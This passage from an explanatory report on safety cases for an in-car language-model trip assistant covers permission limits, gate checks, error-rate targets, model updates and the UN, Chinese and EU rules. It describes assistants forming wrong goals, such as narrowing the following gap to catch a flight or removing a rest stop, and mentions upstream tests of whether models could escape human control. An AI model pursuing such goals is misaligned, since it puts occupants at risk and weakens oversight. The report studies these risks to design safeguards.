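The assistant makes its plans while the car is on the road, so engineers cannot test each plan in advance. They can reduce the number of possible plans by restricting the assistant's permissions. With three tools instead of twelve, and plans of up to three steps, only 39 sequences are possible (3 + 9 + 27). Engineers can test all 39 with extreme values, such as the shortest permitted headway and the most distant permitted destination.

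Restrictions can also repair the claim about low sun. The sun's position depends only on the time and place, so the gate can calculate how much of a proposed route would face it. The gate could then reject any route with more low sun than the tests covered, and the evidence for the camera would apply again. Some of these rejections would be unnecessary because clouds would block the sun.

But an assistant with few permissions is less useful. In Yu and colleagues' example, the car that recognises a heart attack and drives to a hospital would need authority to change the destination without the passenger's confirmation. The 39 sequences can also occur with any destination, departure time and driver state, so engineers can test only a sample of the combinations. Removing the rest stop takes a single permitted call, which is dangerous only if the driver is tired.

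### No accepted measure or target

Regulators are developing measures of driving that give a warning before anyone gets hurt. The European Commission presented some in October 2026, in a paper that GlobalAutoRegs summarises. The research behind it used a dataset with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, following distance scored 0.883 at distinguishing crashes from normal driving, and time to collision scored 0.832.

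Goal errors have no comparable measure. A manufacturer could easily count how often drivers cancel or change what the assistant has arranged. But drivers also do this when they change their minds, and a driver who trusts the assistant may not notice a mistake until the car reaches the wrong terminal.

A target for the assistant's error rate could come from the acceptance criterion for the whole vehicle. Suppose the driver makes one request an hour and, with the gate in place, one wrong goal in 100,000 leads to a collision. The assistant could then get one request in 100 wrong without exceeding one collision in ten million hours, so physical safety does not require a very accurate assistant if the gate is effective.

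The weak point is the figure of one in 100,000, which nobody has measured. To support it with 95 per cent confidence, engineers would need to observe 300,000 wrong goals without a collision. If the assistant produces one wrong goal every 100 hours, that would take 30 million hours on the road, as long as testing the criterion directly.

Engineers can avoid the wait by deliberately giving a simulated car wrong goals, much as they inject false brake commands. They can run 300,000 such trips, but the result depends on how well they guess which wrong goals the assistant will form. A target based on collisions also doesn't cover the missed flight, so the manufacturer would need a separate target for errors that waste people's time or money.

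### A model that the carmaker did not train

In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) distinguish two kinds of safety work. Downstream safety assesses a system in the setting where people will use it. Engineers start from a hazard, trace its causes and add controls. Upstream safety assesses what a general-purpose model can do before anyone has chosen a use for it. For example, AI companies test whether a model could help someone develop a biological weapon or could escape human control.

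A model can pass the upstream tests and still be unsuitable for a car. For example, a model that refuses all help with weapons may still conclude that a flight time justifies a smaller gap. McDermid and colleagues argue that the risk of a capability depends on its application. In their example, a humanoid robot in a care home needs limits on the force it uses near frail people, while in a factory the most important control may be a way to disable it before maintenance.

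ISO 26262 lets suppliers develop a component without knowing which car will use it, as a "safety element out of context". The supplier states its assumptions about the car, and the carmaker checks them. McDermid and colleagues report that this is difficult even for an electric motor, because one car may have a motor at each wheel and another may have a single motor on the rear axle. A language model has many more possible uses than a motor.

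The best remedy is evidence from the supplier. The carmaker could require by contract a fixed model version, notice of any change, a list of known failures and permission to run its own tests. The EU AI Act helps a little because it requires providers of general-purpose models to document the models' capabilities and limitations for companies that build on them.

An independent audit could cover material that the supplier will not show its customers. In October 2026, the United Kingdom and its vehicle approval agency discussed approving automated driving systems separately from the cars that contain them, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A supplier would then undergo one audit instead of one for each type of car. The paper lists withheld information and unclear legal responsibility among the difficulties, and both would also affect a language model bought from another company.

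A carmaker could instead choose a model with downloadable weights and fine-tune it. It would then control the version but not the original training data. Fine-tuning also carries a risk. Feakins and colleagues cite research in which training on seemingly harmless data had unintended effects. In either case, the carmaker can test how the model behaves but cannot work out from its training which requests it will misinterpret.

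### Updates that void earlier evidence

A new version of the language model does not affect the evidence for the speed controller, the gate or the confirmation rule, because none of them contains the model. The trials with drivers have to start again. Unless the gate limits the route, the evidence about low sun may no longer hold either, because the new version may choose different roads.

The manufacturer can keep the model fixed, repeat the tests before each change and release a new version to a small part of the fleet first. Suppose 1,000 cars receive it, each is driven 400 hours a year, and drivers make one request an hour, or about 33,000 a month in total. If the old version got 1 per cent wrong, engineers would expect about 330 errors in a month. A rise to 1.2 per cent would produce about 396, a difference too large to attribute to chance. But a new and dangerous error that occurs once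 in 100,000 requests would probably not appear in that month.

Keeping the model fixed works only for a while, because a car may be on the road for fifteen years and a supplier that hosts a model can withdraw old versions much sooner. McDermid and colleagues point out that traditional safety engineering focused on the decision to deploy a system and scrutinized updates less, whereas general-purpose models change quickly and their users can adapt them.

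In an October 2026 proposal to the UN group on AI in vehicles, the Netherlands suggested a different approach. Authorities would audit how a company manages its data, model development, testing, changes and monitoring. According to GlobalAutoRegs, one aim is to avoid a new approval for each model update. This would suit software that changes every month, but a well-run company can still release a worse model. For example, an audit of procedures might not have revealed that Waymo's new prediction method would expose a wrong order of priorities.

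Regulators have not decided how large an update must be to require new evidence. In May 2026, the UN group on automated driving listed system updates and their thresholds for later work, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

### A cabin feature with access to driving

A carmaker might treat a voice assistant like the radio and rate it QM. The protections in ISO 26262 would then stop the assistant's program from overwriting the speed controller's memory or taking its processing time. But they would not stop a permitted call that arrives intact and on time, such as one that changes the car's route by setting a new destination.

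Engineers should therefore classify each tool by what it can make the car do. If a call could contribute to a hazard, the gate that checks the call needs the ASIL of that hazard, while the assistant can remain QM. The booking tool would need no ASIL as long as a booking could not move the car. But if the navigation system picked up the car park's address automatically, as many drivers would like, a booking would change the car's destination.

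The gate can also miss harm that comes from a series of calls that are each acceptable. If traffic reports keep changing, the assistant might alter the route every minute and make the car change lanes repeatedly. Engineers could allow only one route change every ten minutes, but they would have to foresee the problem, and the limit might delay a change that the driver urgently needs.

Regulators are giving this connection less attention than they might have. In May 2026, an early UN draft on AI in vehicles covered driving functions and others, such as occupant monitoring, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). At the June meeting, experts limited the use cases to driving functions and removed the section on others, according to the meeting report in the same source. The narrower scope makes the document easier to finish but leaves out cabin features that influence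 driving indirectly.

### Who has the last word

Suppose a company owns the car and forbids toll roads. The driver wants to take one to catch the flight, a passenger feels ill and wants to stop, and the manufacturer allows stops only in certain places. All four have a reasonable claim to influence the trip. The manufacturer could write down in advance who decides what, for example:

| Decision | Who decides | Limit |
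|---|---|---|
| Following distance | Driver | Never below the manufacturer's two seconds |
| Destination | Driver | The owner may restrict the area |
| Toll roads | Owner | The driver may pay the toll personally |
| Stop because of illness | Any occupant | Only where the manufacturer considers it safe |

Software can enforce such a table if it knows who is speaking, but there is no engineering reason to prefer this table to another. A parent might not want a child to be able to stop the car, and a taxi company might not want passengers to change the destination. The manufacturer also has its own interests, such as directing drivers to car parks that pay it a commission. No rule in the table covers a passenger who is having a heart attack while the driver insists on continuing to the airport.

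UN experts have settled a small part of this question for automated driving. The system must have a way to detect and respond to instructions from road-safety agents, such as police officers. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* lists orders to pull over, avoid a road or refrain from overtaking. The manufacturer may meet the requirement through remote staff or, for some features, by returning control to the driver. These instructions can be given by siren, light, sign or audio message, so the car also needs a way to recognise false ones.

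Even a request to switch off the automation can cause a conflict. In October 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council argued that readers could misinterpret the UN text as requiring a handover whenever the user asks for one. Under their proposal, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises, some features would begin the handover only if the system could tell that the user was available to drive. This is sensible if the driver has fallen asleep, but it also allows the manufacturer's software to override the person in the driving seat.

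### UL 4600, ISO/TS 5083 and the BIG argument

Three documents about safety cases could improve the trip assistant's case. UL 4600 is an American standard, first published in 2020, for autonomous products that operate without human supervision. It requires a safety case and lists many topics the case should address, but does not set numerical pass marks for road performance. A team that had forgotten to consider changes by a supplier, for example, could discover the omission from the lists, but would still have to decide what evidence was sufficient.

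ISO/TS 5083 is a technical specification for automated driving at Levels 3 and 4. Chen and colleagues describe it as a framework that combines the principles of ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 and extends them to cars that no longer rely on the driver as the safety fallback. It also treats AI algorithms as software components that need their own safety documents and validation. It could help the example car's engineers connect the claims about the speed controller and the camera. It suits the motorway automation better than the assistant, because the assistant does not drive.

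The BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) argument, which Habli, Hawkins and colleagues proposed in 2025, is a pattern for safety cases about AI systems. Feakins and colleagues describe it as a comprehensive argument that includes ethical questions throughout a system's life. A manufacturer could use it to show an assessor the reasons behind the table of permissions, such as why a passenger's illness should outweigh an owner's wish to save money, though two manufacturers could still answer such questions differently.

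None of the three supplies an accepted error rate for goals, so the claim that the assistant puts safety before punctuality would remain unsupported.

### The UN rules on automated driving

The UN rules come in two versions with closely matching technical requirements. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicle types before sale, such as Japan, South Korea and the members of the European Union. Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 is for a wider group that includes the United States, China and Canada. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that the UN Regulation is binding on countries that apply it, while the GTR is a template that each country must decide how to adopt.

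Both passed the UN's vehicle forum in June 2026, but Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the parties to the underlying agreement on 30 July. The regulation takes effect six months later, at the end of January 2027, unless more than one-fifth of the parties object. The forum established the GTR on 24 June with twelve votes in favour and three abstentions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

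The rules apply from Level 3 upwards, so they would cover the example car's motorway automation. The manufacturer must show that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The system must avoid collisions, obey traffic law and hand control back safely. The manufacturer also needs a safety management system, a safety case and a programme for monitoring cars in use. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports a session in which Japan's representative explained that the rules rely on these three measures more than on strict tests with pass marks.

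A safety case for approval would therefore contain most of the claims about speed, low sun and headway. An authority could also ask about the assistant wherever its choices affect driving, because the manufacturer has to cover reasonably foreseeable conditions. But the rules define the driving task as the "real-time operational and tactical functions" needed to operate the vehicle, such as steering (operational) and choosing a gap or a lane (tactical). The definition leaves out choosing a destination, which is usually called a strategic function, so a car that drives safely and lawfully to the wrong airport would meet the requirements.

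The duty to obey traffic law would still rule out some wrong goals, including those behind Tesla's rolling stops and Waymo's decision to pass a school bus with its stop arm extended. In those cases, the law already determined which aim came first. The rules do not require the manufacturer to show how a system ranks aims when every option is legal, or whether it has understood its passenger.

Experts have begun work on the next phase. In October, Japan proposed examining systems in which one AI model does everything from perception to decision-making, because investigators may be unable to find the cause of an accident involving such a system. This work could lead to requirements for evidence about how a model makes decisions. So far, GlobalAutoRegs lists only a plan to identify the issues, discuss them and then consider amendments.

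The United States has no federal safety regulation for automated driving. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that a country must begin its own process to adopt such a regulation, but may decline to adopt it if it gives its reasons. NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance and is accepting comments until 31 July 2027. The proposed chapters include safety cases and compliance with the laws of different jurisdictions, but none is specifically about the goals a vehicle pursues.

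### China's mandatory standard

China's GB 44721-2026, which replaces a voluntary standard from 2024, is the country's first mandatory safety standard for automated driving at Levels 3 and 4. The industry ministry announced it on 4 August 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to People's Daily's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026). TechNode's *China makes mandatory L3/L4 autonomous-driving standard public* (2026) reports that the final text was public by early September.

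Before launching a new model in China, carmakers must give regulators a set of safety documents. According to Yicai Global's *China Unveils First Mandatory Standards for L3, L4 Autonomous Driving*, these describe the system's functions, its architecture and operating principles, and the risks of automated driving. The version that IGARR's *China* (2026) described in March also included an assessment of the safety case. China's representative told the UN working party that the national rules build on the draft GTR and add more detailed provisions.

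According to TechNode, the final standard covers the driving task, interaction between people and the system, notices to users, safety assurance and remote assistance. A regulator could ask under several of these headings how a trip assistant affects the car's driving, but none of them requires evidence that the assistant has formed the right goal.

### The EU AI Act and vehicles

Under the EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, AI that serves as a safety component of a car can count as high-risk. However, the Act's requirements for high-risk systems do not apply directly to vehicles under the EU's type-approval laws. Instead, the European Commission must take them into account when it writes new technical rules for vehicles. Feakins and colleagues ask whether carmakers will have high-risk obligations even though they cannot see inside a bought-in model. For a type-approved car, those obligations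 would have to come through the vehicle rules.

The EU already has rules of this kind for fully automated vehicles, in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). It amended them in 2026 to add specifications for automated valet parking. The rules do not cover the example car, which needs a driver who can take over. Regulation No. 185 would cover the car once the EU applies it.

The Act's requirements for high-risk systems include risk management, good training data, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. Human oversight comes closest to a goal check, because a person who understands what the assistant is doing can stop it. But the Act defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use its provider intends, and risk management starts from that purpose and from foreseeable misuse. The provider can state that the trip assistant is for planning trips, but the driver decides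 the purpose of each trip.
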